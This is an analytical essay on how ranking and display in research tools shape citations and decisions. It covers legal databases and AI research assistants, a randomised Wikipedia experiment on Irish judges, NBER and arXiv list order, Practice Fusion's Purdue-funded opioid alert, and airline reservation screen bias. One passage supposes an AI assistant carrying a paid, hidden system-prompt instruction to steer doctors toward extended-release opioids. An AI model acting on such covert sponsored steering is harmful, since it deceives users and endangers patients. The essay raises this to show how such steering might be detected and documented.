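Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, tested how well popularity alone predicts what a court will cite. They gave programs the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights and had them predict which earlier judgments the court would cite. A program that ignored the facts and listed the thousand most-cited judgments found 39 per cent of the cited judgments, whereas a random thousand would have included less than 10 per cent. Matching the text found 62 per cent, and adding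 citation counts raised that to 71 per cent.

A common way to combine two such rankings is to give each judgment $d$ a score based on its position in both:

$$s(d) = \frac{1}{\kappa + r_{\text{text}}(d)} + \frac{1}{\kappa + r_{\text{cites}}(d)}$$

Here $r_{\text{text}}$ is the judgment's position when sorted by text, $r_{\text{cites}}$ is its position when sorted by citations, and $\kappa$ is a constant. Suppose $\kappa$ is 30. An obscure judgment that is fifth on text and 300th on citations scores 0.032. A famous one that is 40th on text but first on citations scores 0.047, so the user sees the famous one first. If the programmer gives the citation part a tenth of the weight, the order reverses.

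On 1.84 million American federal opinions, by contrast, the best weight for citation counts was zero, meaning that they added nothing to a search of the text. The wording that later judges had used when they cited a case helped in both collections, and in the European test it raised the share found to 80 per cent. A good retrieval system may therefore not need to reward popularity directly. But judges have to cite a case before their descriptions can help anyone find it, so this method also favours cases that somebody has already noticed.

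Liu and colleagues also point out that many researchers, when testing these programs, count a case as relevant only if a court cited it, so a program can score well just by returning popular cases. Such a test would mark a useful precedent as a wrong answer if every lawyer and judge had overlooked it. A company that tuned its software to score well on these tests would build the profession's existing habits into the ranking without anyone deciding to.

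Evidence on commercial databases is limited. Yao describes a University of Cincinnati study that compared Westlaw and Lexis results on antitrust and market power with a statistical map of the words in court opinions. The databases returned the classic cases, while the map brought up less famous cases that were influential among practitioners. The study covered only one area of law, so it does not show how strongly either company favours well-cited cases in general.

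In *The Legal Tech Bro Blues*, Mignanelli fears that generative AI will put stare decisis, the rule that courts follow precedent, "on steroids". He argues that language models give little weight to experiences that few people have written down, because the models learn from documents. He offers no data, but part of his argument could be tested. If AI tools entrench the best-known cases, citation concentration should rise faster among lawyers who use the tools than among similar lawyers who don't.

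### When software reads the results

Ranking matters more when a language model summarises the results for the lawyer. According to Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel Overview Brochure* (2026), Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research feature searches the database and writes a summary from the "top results", with a list of key cases, statutes and regulations. A lawyer using an ordinary search can scroll past the first ten cases if she dislikes them, but a summary gives her one account of the law, and she may not realise that a slightly different ranking would have produced another. LexisNexis has sold a similar assistant, Lexis+ AI, since 2023. It also retrieves documents and writes an answer with linked citations, but it may not rank cases as the older Lexis Advance did.

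VentureBeat's *The anti-ChatGPT* reports that Deep Research, the newer Thomson Reuters tool, takes about ten minutes on average and draws on more than 20 billion documents. Because it searches repeatedly, it should depend less on any one ranking, much as the Hofstra students could recover from a bad first search.

West's editors still play a part in this process. Westlaw's ordinary search already used headnotes and Key Numbers in its ranking when Mart studied it, and Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Advantage features* still lists both among the product's tools. Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, told Mart in 2012 that "all of our algorithms are created by humans." He later told reporters that the company instructs its AI agents in how to use Key Numbers, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities* (2025). The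 agents also use KeyCite, which checks whether a decision is still good law.

The Key Number System may therefore influence lawyers who never open a digest. Berring thought people learned to think in West's headings by using them. Deep Research can start from the headings itself, and the lawyer may notice them only if she checks its steps. A researcher could test how often this affects the answer by running a set of questions. She would count how many cited cases the agent found through a Key Number and how many through a text search.

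The software also helps frame the legal problem. Since Deep Research picks out the legal concepts in a question, it would probably have helped the student who typed "habituality". But if a thousand lawyers describe similar facts to one assistant, it may suggest the same concept to most of them. Kuh, by contrast, expected online research to make lawyers' theories more varied. Rival products may not offset this as well as rival rankings do, because different companies can build on the same few language models. However, a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and lawyers word their questions differently. Researchers could test this by putting Krieger and Kuh's tenant problem to several assistants fifty times each, in different words, and counting how often the answers start from the lease and how often from negligence.

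Invented citations are a separate problem. *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, somebody cited a real authority for a point it did not support. A judge or opponent can catch both kinds of error by looking up the citation. It is much harder to catch an answer that cites five real cases accurately but leaves out a sixth that would have helped the client more.

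An omission can still lead to an error. Demir took multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had held, removed the right answer from some of them and added the option "none of these". Six general language models then picked a wrong holding between 38 and 86 per cent of the time. If a search fails to retrieve the best authority, a model may likewise overstate what the next best one supports. Most of the models Demir tested were small and cheap, and none could search for more cases, so a good research agent may do better.

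### What the makers disclose

Mart accepts that companies treat their ranking formulas as trade secrets, but she thinks they could say much more without revealing them. She wants them to explain in general terms what the software puts first, how it classifies documents, which documents it links together and what it filters out. LexisNexis gave her more information after she raised the idea with one of its representatives. Fastcase went further and let users see the factors in its ranking and change their weights. A lawyer looking for an overlooked case could then reduce the weight of citation counts.

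By 2023 Yao could list a fair number of ranking factors. Westlaw's included citations, Key Numbers and a case's later treatment, and Fastcase used sixteen. But he found it unclear how much weight each factor carried or whether there were others. A list without weights is of limited use because the same two factors can produce opposite rankings when weighted differently, as the example of the obscure and the famous judgment shows.

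Competition gives legal research companies a stronger reason to keep their ranking formulas secret than the risk of manipulation does. Thomson Reuters fought ROSS in court for six years over the use of its headnotes, so it is unlikely to publish anything that would help a rival copy Westlaw's ranking. Web search companies also have to worry that website owners who knew the formula would rewrite their pages to climb the rankings. This concern hardly applies to case law, because judges don't write opinions to rank highly on Westlaw.

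The companies are more open about the steps their AI tools take. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal features* says that users can watch Deep Research work through a question step by step, and the company offers research logs. These help a lawyer check whether the software searched under the wrong topic. But a log can record every search without explaining why one case ranked above another, and a busy lawyer may not read it.

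Outsiders have trouble checking the tools. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, as saying that "we know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems". He and his co-authors attribute this partly to the cost of good tests, the confidentiality of legal data and the incentives of whoever runs the tests. One of their suggestions is that a public body test the tools, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already does for facial recognition.

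Such tests usually count errors, so they would miss much of the effect of an editorial choice. To study selection, a tester could repeat Mart's comparison with AI assistants. The tester would ask each one the same questions and record which cases it cites and which it retrieves but leaves out. The companies could also publish when they change their rankings, without revealing anything about the formula. Mart's two searches show that Lexis's results changed considerably between 2013 and 2016. If LexisNexis published the date of each change, researchers could check whether its customers' briefs began to cite different cases soon afterwards while Westlaw customers' briefs did not.

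## Experiments on what judges and scholars cite

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis could test whether their rankings influence lawyers by showing customers results in different orders at random. Outsiders can't do that, so Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022), a group from MIT, Maynooth University and Cornell, used Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. For *Trial by Internet*, they posted articles on some Irish Supreme Court decisions, held back articles on others, and counted how often Irish judges then cited each decision. As far as they knew, nobody had run a randomised field experiment on judges before, except on matters of court procedure.

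### Pairs of precedents

Wikipedia covered only nine Irish Supreme Court decisions when the experiment began in early 2019, which left room for many new articles. The Irish courts publish their judgments online for free, but without the headnotes, subject headings and lists of later citing cases that publishers sell. A judge's assistant who wanted a quick summary could open a subscription database or type the case's name into Google.

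The researchers picked 154 decisions from 2000 to 2017. They favoured decisions that courts cited often, because a change in how often courts cite a case would not show within a year or two if they cite it only once every twenty years. They paired decisions from the same year and area of law that had similar citation records and press coverage. Law students wrote most of the articles, with the same student covering both cases in a pair, and the researchers randomly chose which of the two to publish online. Differences in the importance of the cases or the skill of the writers should therefore cancel out on average. The 77 published articles were the top result in almost every web search for the case's name and had 56,733 views by January 2022.

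### The effect in the High Court

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports the peer-reviewed results. The researchers compared the change in citations to the published cases with the change for the withheld ones. The p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Citing court | Extra citations per case per month | Compared with the year before | p-value |
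|---|---|---|---|
| All three courts | 0.122 | +23% | 0.074 |
| High Court | 0.129 | +66% | below 0.001 |
| Court of Appeal | −0.003 | no clear change | 0.885 |
| Supreme Court | −0.005 | no clear change | 0.931 |

The result for all courts together is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The High Court result is much stronger, and it doesn't look like a chance finding in one subgroup, because the researchers say they had expected the effect to be clearest in courts that hear cases first. It also held when they dropped each pair of cases in turn.

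The size of the effect is less certain. Sixty-six of the 77 articles did not go online until May 2020, and the data run only to the end of that year. Over the whole follow-up, 0.129 extra citations a month is roughly 85 extra High Court citations across all the published cases. In the 2022 draft, the High Court effect was 0.050 a month, less than half the later figure. Most of the gap arose because the withheld cases lost citations while the published ones held roughly steady. The pandemic had reduced the number of judgments, and the follow-up included the courts' summer holiday. The comparison is still fair because both groups went through the same months, but judges and lawyers working from home may have relied on web searches more than usual.

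Thompson and colleagues think workload explains why only the High Court responded. Its judges must hear witnesses and establish the facts before applying the law, and they had one assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the two higher courts. The court's president said on retiring that it needed 17 or 18 more judges. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it experimentally, since they randomised only the articles. Another possible explanation is that lawyers have had longer to find the precedents by the time a dispute reaches an appeal court, so one more summary may add little. Comparing busy and less busy judges within the High Court would help separate the two explanations.

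### Who read the articles, and what they took

Thompson and colleagues also looked at how the High Court used each case. Citations in support of the judge's conclusion rose by 0.017 a month, an 85 per cent increase, while citations to cases the judge distinguished or rejected rose by only 0.001. If lawyers alone had used Wikipedia, both sides would have found the cases with published articles, and judges would have followed some and distinguished others. The researchers took the difference as a sign that judges or their assistants were reading the articles themselves.

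This evidence is thin. The difference between the two kinds of citation has a p-value of 0.083, and negative citations are so rare (fewer than one for every two cases since they were decided) that a rise would be hard to detect within a few months. The researchers could not get the lawyers' written arguments, which would have settled much of the question. The question matters to the people in court because an opponent can challenge a lawyer's mistaken reading of a case, but nobody can respond to what a judge reads alone.

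Most of the extra citations, 0.108 of the 0.129, were neutral, meaning that a judge mentioned a case to describe the general state of the law. (The legal database that supplied the data classified the citations, so even this experiment relied on a private publisher's editorial choices.) A neutral citation can still influence how a judge sees a problem, but it is weaker evidence of changed reasoning than a citation to a precedent that the decision depends on.

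To look for changed reasoning more directly, the researchers compared the wording of each article with the wording of the judgments that cited its case. They turned each text into a list of word counts, giving little weight to words like "the", and calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{j}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{j}\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the list for the article and $\mathbf{j}$ the list for the judgment. The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Publication raised it by between 0.009 and 0.015, depending on the method, with p-values from 0.035 to 0.137. The rise was about as large when the researchers removed the articles' quotations from the cases, so they concluded that the students' own analysis had influenced the judgments.

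That conclusion is stronger than the measure can support. Word counts ignore word order, so they cannot distinguish an argument from its opposite. The comparison also includes only judgments that cite the case, and publication changed which judgments those were. For example, an article that stresses what a ruling says about landowners may bring the case to the attention of a judge already writing about landowners. Her judgment will share the article's vocabulary even if she never borrows a phrase from it. Random assignment protects the citation count from this kind of problem, but not the comparison of wording.

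### Experimenting on courts

The ethics boards of MIT and Maynooth approved the experiment, which Thompson and colleagues called a "friendly stress-test" of judges' vulnerability to Wikipedia. The judges did not know about it, since telling them would have spoiled the result. The obvious objection is that people with cases before the High Court had not agreed to take part. If a student had misdescribed a ruling, someone might have lost a case partly because of it and never found out.

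In the experiment's defence, law teachers supervised the students, who had access to the legal sources that judges use. Anyone else could have posted the same articles without review. An accurate summary of a binding decision is also more likely to help a court than to mislead it. This defence is convincing because the researchers varied only whether an article appeared. Posting two differently slanted accounts of the same ruling would be much harder to justify, although it would most directly test whether a summary's framing changes how judges reason.

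The Irish result fits with the earlier experiment by Thompson and Hanley, in which Wikipedia articles influenced the wording of scientific papers. Repeating the Irish experiment with judges elsewhere may be difficult. Flanagan told Legal Cheek that he would expect a larger influence in the UK, because Wikipedia covers more British cases, but that this coverage would also make an experiment harder to run. An easier alternative would be to post any of the 77 withheld Irish articles that are still offline, at randomly chosen dates, and see whether citations to each case rise after its article appears.

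### First place in an economists' email

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation whose working papers circulate widely among economists, emails a list of its new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues studied about 2,000 papers over 104 weeks. Papers listed first received about 33 per cent more views, 30 per cent more downloads and 27 per cent more citations than others announced in the same week.

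The email listed papers by number, not in a randomized order. NBER staff checked each submission, for instance to see whether the authors had disclosed their funding, and a computer gave it the next number when the checks were complete. The employee in charge said no author had ever asked her about placement, so economists were apparently not racing for the top position as astrophysicists did on arXiv. First place was also unrelated to how many authors a paper had or whether one of them was highly cited.

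The order depended partly on the day of submission and on delays in checking, since delayed papers tended to appear higher on the list. Feenberg and colleagues adjusted for both and found that neither predicted citations. The remaining variation in order is close to random, though this is less certain than with the deliberate randomisation in Ireland.

The effect on views and downloads is well established. The effect on citations is estimated less precisely, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 52 per cent, because each week has only one first paper. Citations also did not decline steadily further down the list. Feenberg and colleagues think many subscribers skim the first few titles until another email or a colleague interrupts them. Expertise did little to reduce the effect, since subscribers with university addresses favoured the first paper almost as strongly as other subscribers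 did.

In September 2015 the NBER began to randomise the order of papers in each announcement. That removes any lasting advantage for particular kinds of paper, but readers who skim will still favour whatever comes first. In a VoxEU article, the researchers mentioned another option, building the bias into the ordering software "to achieve policymaker objectives". A tool's owner who did that would deliberately steer readers with an effect that the NBER had produced by accident.

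### How accidental is an accident?

arXiv's listings pose a harder problem because many authors aimed for the top. Among astrophysics papers, those submitted in the first ten minutes after the deadline had a median of 20 citations, against 9 for papers that arrived after the first half-hour. The papers that Haque and Ginsparg counted as lucky had reached the top because few people had submitted that day or because staff had moved an earlier paper. In two branches of theoretical particle physics, such accidental first places went with median citation counts 38 and 71 per cent higher.

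Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, then found that papers at the end of the list in those two branches also did better than papers in the middle. Some readers used a web page that showed the list in reverse, and others may have started paying attention again near the end.

The middle of the list also contained more papers from Europe and Asia, because the deadline fell at four in the afternoon on the American east coast. North American papers generally had more citations, so geography might have explained part of the apparent effect of position. Haque and Ginsparg concluded that it did not, but their figures are mixed. In the more mathematical branch, European papers that were first by accident had a median of 12 citations, compared with 8 for those in the middle. For North American papers, the medians were 12 and 11. In the other branch, both groups had a large advantage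 in first place.

European authors who landed near the top of the list had usually submitted late in the evening. Haque and Ginsparg wondered whether physicists who work at night write papers that others cite more. Unlike random assignment, even accidental timing can therefore sort authors by their habits.

Some users suggested that arXiv randomise its lists too. Others objected that readers benefit when authors push their best papers to the top. Haque and Ginsparg preferred personalised lists, which would stop a whole field from reading the same papers in the same order each day. Such lists would also make it harder for outsiders to see the order each reader was shown.

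### What chance placement proves

Suppose a tool makes some sources prominent and people later cite those sources more. The observed gap in citations, $G$, has two parts:

$$G = E + B$$

Here $E$ is the effect of prominence, and $B$ is the gap that would have existed anyway because the prominent sources were better or more useful. Random assignment makes $B$ zero on average, so $G$ estimates $E$.

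$B$ was probably large for West's headings, which followed subjects that were already growing. It can also be large in modern tools. *CITECHOICE* (2026) reports that AI search systems cited sources in first place 42 percentage points more often than sources in fifth place. But moving a source above its competitor raised its citation rate by only about 8 points, and a follow-up test found no increase.

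Unlike the history of West, the experiments and near-experiments on Wikipedia, the NBER and arXiv support the claim that trained professionals cite some sources more because of where or whether a tool displays them. Haque and Ginsparg describe similar evidence from a newspaper strike. Research that newspapers covered in normal times gained citations, but research covered in stories written during the strike but never seen by readers did not get the same increase.

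More readers do not always mean more citations, though. Haque and Ginsparg also describe a trial in which eleven journals made randomly chosen articles free to read. People downloaded those articles more often, but a year later researchers had cited them no more than the rest. Perhaps most of the extra readers were not researchers, or the researchers who would have cited the articles already had subscriptions.

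### Did any outcome or doctrine change?

None of these studies measured whether the law or a science changed. Thompson and colleagues did not look at who won the Irish cases. The High Court had to follow the Supreme Court's decisions whether or not Wikipedia covered them, so some of the extra citations may have made judgments more complete without changing the result. In physics, Haque and Ginsparg suggest that several papers may serve a citing author about equally well, and that early visibility helps determine which one becomes the conventional reference. If so, early visibility affects who gets credit without changing the citing author's argument.

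Credit can still affect a field in the long run. Feenberg and colleagues point out that universities use citation counts to decide on promotion and tenure. If a list regularly favoured one kind of economics, the people who practise it might get more jobs and train more students. The field's values could then change even if no reader's reasoning did. But this would take years, and being listed first for one week contributes little to a career.

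Chance placement can show an effect on citations because it favours no particular kind of source, but that also makes it badly suited to showing a change in values. The papers that happened to come first in the NBER's email had no outlook in common, so their advantages did not push economics in any direction. West's headings and a commercial ranking formula favour the same kinds of source every day, so their effects might add up. They might also partly cancel, because a source gains prominence only relative to others. If every Irish decision had a Wikipedia article, the 77 cases could lose much of their advantage.

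Researchers could extend the Irish design to test effects on case outcomes more directly. They would choose decisions that clearly favour one side, such as immigration rulings that help applicants, and publish articles on a random half. They would then check whether applicants won more often in High Court cases to which the rulings with articles applied than in those to which the other rulings applied. They would have to identify these cases by their facts rather than their citations, to avoid the problem that weakens the comparison of wording. Because an article adds one or two citations per decision per year, they would also need far more than 154 decisions or many years of data.

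## Practice Fusion: paid alerts in doctors' software

The experiments on Wikipedia, arXiv and the NBER's email tested placements that favoured no particular kind of source. In 2016, by contrast, an opioid manufacturer paid the American software company Practice Fusion to show doctors a message about pain treatment. The manufacturer expected the message to increase its opioid sales. Federal prosecutors later obtained the emails and sales forecasts, which are direct evidence of motive.

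Practice Fusion made an electronic health record, the program doctors use to keep patients' histories and plan treatment. Tens of thousands of providers used it, generally for free. Drug manufacturers provided part of the company's income by paying it to create clinical decision support alerts, which are messages during a visit that suggest a test or treatment for the doctor to consider. Creating an alert requires deciding which patients trigger it, how to word it and which treatments to list.

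Practice Fusion agreed that the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) was true, so most of the story is undisputed. The document calls the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X". Brouwer's *Criminal Conspiracy Alleged By Vermont Prosecutors Involved Purdue Pharma* identified the company as the maker of OxyContin.

### The sales forecast

When Practice Fusion and Purdue began talks in 2013, they discussed using the software to check whether patients had a history of substance abuse before starting long-term opioid treatment, but they never built that alert. By March 2015, a Practice Fusion salesperson was telling colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling because doctors had become hesitant, and that Purdue was considering pain assessments at every visit. Practice Fusion advertised its software as able to "influence provider behavior".

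Purdue wanted to sell more extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours. These are more dangerous than immediate-release opioids and were more profitable for Purdue. Practice Fusion's staff forecast that an alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. The staff also offered a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

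In a contract that took effect on 1 March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alerts and $144,600 for an analysis of past data, $959,700 in all. Both companies promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of Purdue's products specifically. But after the first design call, a Practice Fusion employee wrote that success would mean "increased prescriptions" of Purdue's drugs, adding "APPROPRIATELY".

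### What triggered the alert and what it displayed

The program went live on 6 July 2016 and had three alerts. The first encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. The second suggested the Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about the patient's pain now, on average, and at its worst and least over the past day. It appeared if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in the previous three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third prompted the doctor to write a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had reported pain of four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

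The doctor filled in the plan from an alphabetical menu of treatments, which included non-opioid painkillers, physical therapy, surgery, referral to a specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". A patient who rated the pain from a sprained ankle at five in July and from a sore shoulder at four in September would trigger the third alert. Her doctor would then see extended-release opioids among the options for two unrelated minor injuries.

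Purdue's marketing staff helped to get extended-release opioids into the treatment options. In January 2016 its director of eMarketing, who was not a doctor, asked for a box marked "Extended Release Opioid initiated", because he thought it would prompt the doctor to reassess the treatment later. The Practice Fusion manager in charge of the account, who wasn't a doctor either, then added the drugs to the options. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of prescribing them, approved the change.

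According to the Department of Justice's criminal charges (2020), Purdue's marketers also chose the questionnaire. Days earlier, a Purdue physician had listed concerns, including that the questionnaire "can increase ERO use" (extended-release opioid use). The physician also warned in the list, "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy".

### Where it departed from the guidelines

Two weeks after the contract took effect, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. The CDC recommended trying non-opioid treatments first. If doctors did start opioids, it advised beginning with immediate-release ones at the lowest effective dose. It advised considering extended-release ones only for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. People working on the alert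 at both companies read the guideline but did not include its recommendations in the alert.

The designers took most of the menu from a *New England Journal of Medicine* article about opioid abuse and added opioids at Purdue's request. They left out the article's warning that it was not meant as instruction on treating chronic pain, its listing of extended-release drugs among the risk factors for overdose, and its recommended ways to screen patients for addiction.

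The menu listed treatments alphabetically, which did not give opioids a prominent position but did discard the CDC's ranking. A doctor who didn't already know the guideline would see a last resort presented as an ordinary alternative. The menu also put short-acting and extended-release opioids in one entry, although the guideline treated them very differently. The alert's makers could therefore steer doctors by choosing what to include and how to group it, while keeping the list in alphabetical order.

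### Did doctors prescribe more opioids?

The alerts appeared more than 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed them in spring 2019. By the end of November 2016, they had reached 97,000 providers during visits with 7.5 million patients. Practice Fusion told Purdue that December that prescriptions had shifted from immediate-release towards extended-release opioids since the alerts began. It later admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't.

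The Department of Justice estimated in the charges that the alerts had caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Practice Fusion did not admit to that number, but the statement it accepted includes a heading that attributes additional prescriptions to the alerts.

The estimate comes from comparing providers who received the alerts with those who did not. The alerts appeared for patients in pain, and doctors who see many such patients would prescribe more opioids anyway, so the background difference $B$ in the earlier formula, $G = E + B$, could be large. Unless prosecutors adjusted for it, their figure probably overstates the effect. The shift that Practice Fusion reported to Purdue is also weak evidence, because prescribing may have been changing for other reasons.

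The two companies presented a more flattering result on a poster at a public symposium: the share of care plans that mentioned opioids had fallen from 33.1 to 20.2 per cent. But providers with the alerts were completing between 4,800 and 6,300 more plans a month than providers without them. If the total number of plans had risen by more than 64 per cent, the number mentioning opioids would have risen even as their share fell. The poster also left out actual prescriptions, which Purdue had paid to increase.

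Better evidence of the alerts' effect may exist. In October 2016 Purdue's staff suggested comparing a "test group" of providers with a "control group". If Practice Fusion assigned providers at random, the difference in prescriptions between the groups would be a good estimate of that effect. More than 400 case documents are available online, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, and a researcher could search them for the assignment method.

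The alerts probably increased prescribing, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Even 50,000 extra prescriptions would be one for every 4,600 alerts. A prescription is closer to a professional's reasoning than a citation is, because it is a decision about a patient. But a doctor can accept a suggestion during a busy visit without changing her general view of opioids, so higher sales would not show that the profession's values had changed.

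### What Practice Fusion admitted and what it paid

Practice Fusion settled with the government in January 2020 for $145 million. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) accounts for about $26.4 million of this, through a fine and the forfeiture of Purdue's payments. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges after three years if the company kept to the agreement's terms. The company admitted that it had solicited and taken an illegal payment for the pain alert, and that both sides had expected the alert to raise sales.

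The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, most of which Practice Fusion did not admit. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government alleged that Practice Fusion had made fourteen sponsored-alert deals between 2013 and 2017, including the one with Purdue. It alleged that sponsors had helped choose the guidelines and triggers and had sometimes written the text. It also accused the company of obtaining federal certification for its software by misrepresenting what the software could do.

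Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to three federal felonies. One was a conspiracy to break the kickback law through its payments to Practice Fusion. The other two concerned wider conduct, including payments to doctors, so Purdue's penalties do not measure how seriously the government took the alert.

### What a doctor could and could not see

A doctor who saw the alert had little reason to suspect it was an advertisement, because it named no brand and most of its options were not opioids. If she knew the CDC guideline, she might have thought the menu was badly designed, but she could not have known that a marketing director had asked for one of the options. She also saw only her own patients, so she would not have noticed an effect as small as one prescription in thousands of alerts.

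A system prompt could steer a doctor with even less chance of discovery. Suppose a drug company paid the maker of an AI assistant to add a standing instruction to include extended-release opioids whenever a patient has twice reported pain of four or more. The doctor would read about the drug within an otherwise sensible answer. With Practice Fusion's software, she could tell which suggestion came from an alert and show the menu to a pain specialist. An assistant's answers vary, so a single screenshot would be much weaker evidence. Someone would have to compare many answers with and without the instruction, as researchers have since done with paid steering by chat assistants.

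The hidden instruction could be easier to prove once investigators had it, though, because it would be written in plain English. The Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required Practice Fusion to keep every version of its code that it used for certification or government testing. A similar duty to keep old system prompts would preserve the evidence of what a company had told its model to do.

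### The kickback law and what it misses

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully solicit or accept payment for recommending, or arranging the purchase of, something that a federal health programme may pay for. Medicare and Medicaid paid for many opioid prescriptions, so the law covered the alert. Practice Fusion was the first maker of electronic health records to face a criminal case. The law applied because of the payment, so prosecutors did not have to prove that any patient had received the wrong drug.

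The law can therefore be used against paid steering, but not against the same design choice made without payment. If Practice Fusion's designers had listed all opioids together to shorten the menu, doctors would have seen the same options, but the company would not have taken a kickback. It also would not have broken this law by failing to think of an alert that screens patients for addiction. Even when a sponsored alert benefits patients, whether the deal is lawful depends on what the sponsor paid for. A former federal health official recalls in *When sponsored CDS is a crime* (2020) that one of Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts, which reminded doctors to immunise patients, was evidence-based and led to more immunisations.

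Prosecutors also have to find the payment. Practice Fusion told the government several times that it had found nothing troubling, and cooperated fully only after prosecutors had investigated covertly and said they were ready to bring charges. Purdue's internal checks had also failed. A Purdue lawyer who attended the December 2016 presentation objected that the program had not had a proper legal review and considered pausing it. Practice Fusion then supplied materials for the review that did not explain the program's commercial purpose, and the alerts continued for more than two years.

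The settlement therefore required an outside organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion used it. According to the Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, prosecutors alleged that the company had given this organisation too little access, left some of its expenses unpaid and failed to replace it when it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement, but in March 2022 it accepted a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension.

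### Disclosure rules for alerts

The government could also control alerts through certification, because doctors needed certified software to collect some federal incentive payments. However, the certification claims against Practice Fusion concerned data export and standard medical vocabularies, not the pain alert.

The 2014 certification standards required health-records software to let users look up an alert's published source, its developer, its date and who had funded its development. The former official helped write this disclosure rule. He had earlier worked at Allscripts, another health-records company, where drug companies had offered to sponsor alerts. He knew that his federal office could not ban such deals but hoped that disclosure would discourage their misuse. He found one Practice Fusion alert, about the rare Gaucher disease, that named the drug company Genzyme as its funder.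 It is unknown whether all the others named their funders. Even a complete entry for the pain alert would have shown doctors only who paid for it, not that marketers had edited the menu.

From January 2025, certified software that offered predictive tools, such as a score for a patient's risk of sepsis, had to disclose 31 facts about each one, including who had paid for it, what data it had learned from and how well it performed. In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services repealed that requirement, effective late December. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), officials argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions and that complying with the rule discouraged investment. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the descriptions' main readers were the hospital staff who buy the tools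 and check their safety.

The pain alert followed fixed rules about pain scores, so it would not have counted as a predictive tool. The HTI-5 proposal also covered ordinary alerts. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* describes a plan to retire the older decision-support standard and cut disclosure requirements from its replacement. But Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) reports that officials significantly scaled back the proposal, so the proposal is a poor guide to which duties remain for alerts like Practice Fusion's.

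Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals buying predictive tools to demand the 31 facts in their contracts. A large hospital may well get them. A small practice that uses free software, as many of Practice Fusion's customers did, has much less bargaining power and probably nobody whose job is to read the facts.

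## Airline reservation screens: a rule against biased ranking

The kickback law applied to Practice Fusion's alert because Purdue had paid for it. In 1984 American regulators took a different approach with airlines and regulated the ranking itself. Several airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used to look up flights, and had programmed them to list their own flights first. Display bias means ordering results in this way, to favour a tool's owner or a paying party over the user's stated needs. The airline systems are useful evidence on whether a law can make a ranking fair, but not on a field's values, because the airlines wanted to sell tickets, not to change anyone's idea of a good flight.

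### How agents came to depend on the airlines' computers

In the early 1970s, travel agents looked up schedules in a printed book, the Official Airline Guide, checked fares in volumes of tariffs, and telephoned the airline to ask for a seat. Airlines tried several times to build a shared computer system for agents but failed. In 1976 United announced that it would offer agents its own system, Apollo, and American soon followed with Sabre. Both included other airlines' flights, at first without charge, because agents had little use for a system that covered only one airline.

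Congress deregulated the airline industry in 1978, and airlines began changing fares and routes so often that travel agents needed computers to keep up. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, reported in a proposal for new rules in the Federal Register (1984) that agents sold more than 60 per cent of air travel, and that agencies with a reservation system produced about 90 per cent of that revenue. Sabre's customers accounted for 43 per cent of all agency revenue and Apollo's for 27 per cent. Some cities depended heavily on one system, with Sabre holding 88 per cent of the market in Dallas–Fort Worth and Apollo 72 per cent in Denver.

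Few travel agencies had a second reservation system to compare with the first. United required Apollo customers to use Apollo for at least 95 per cent of bookings that included a United flight, which made a rival system almost useless to them.

### Adding minutes to a rival's flight

The Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985) explains one method of bias with a hypothetical trip from Denver to New York. A customer wants to leave around noon. Frontier has a flight at noon and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25, but Apollo adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight and so lists United's first. The agent could still see the true departure times. But a screen had room for only eight flights, so a penalty could push a convenient flight onto the next screen, where an agent might not look.

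Owners also sold better positions. Western bought them from American, and Delta from United. These "co-hosts" competed little with the owner, paid it fees and helped market its system.

Suppose an airline called North owns a system, West is its co-host and South is a competitor. North ranks flights by this score, lowest first:

$$\text{score} = \text{elapsed minutes} + \text{penalty}$$

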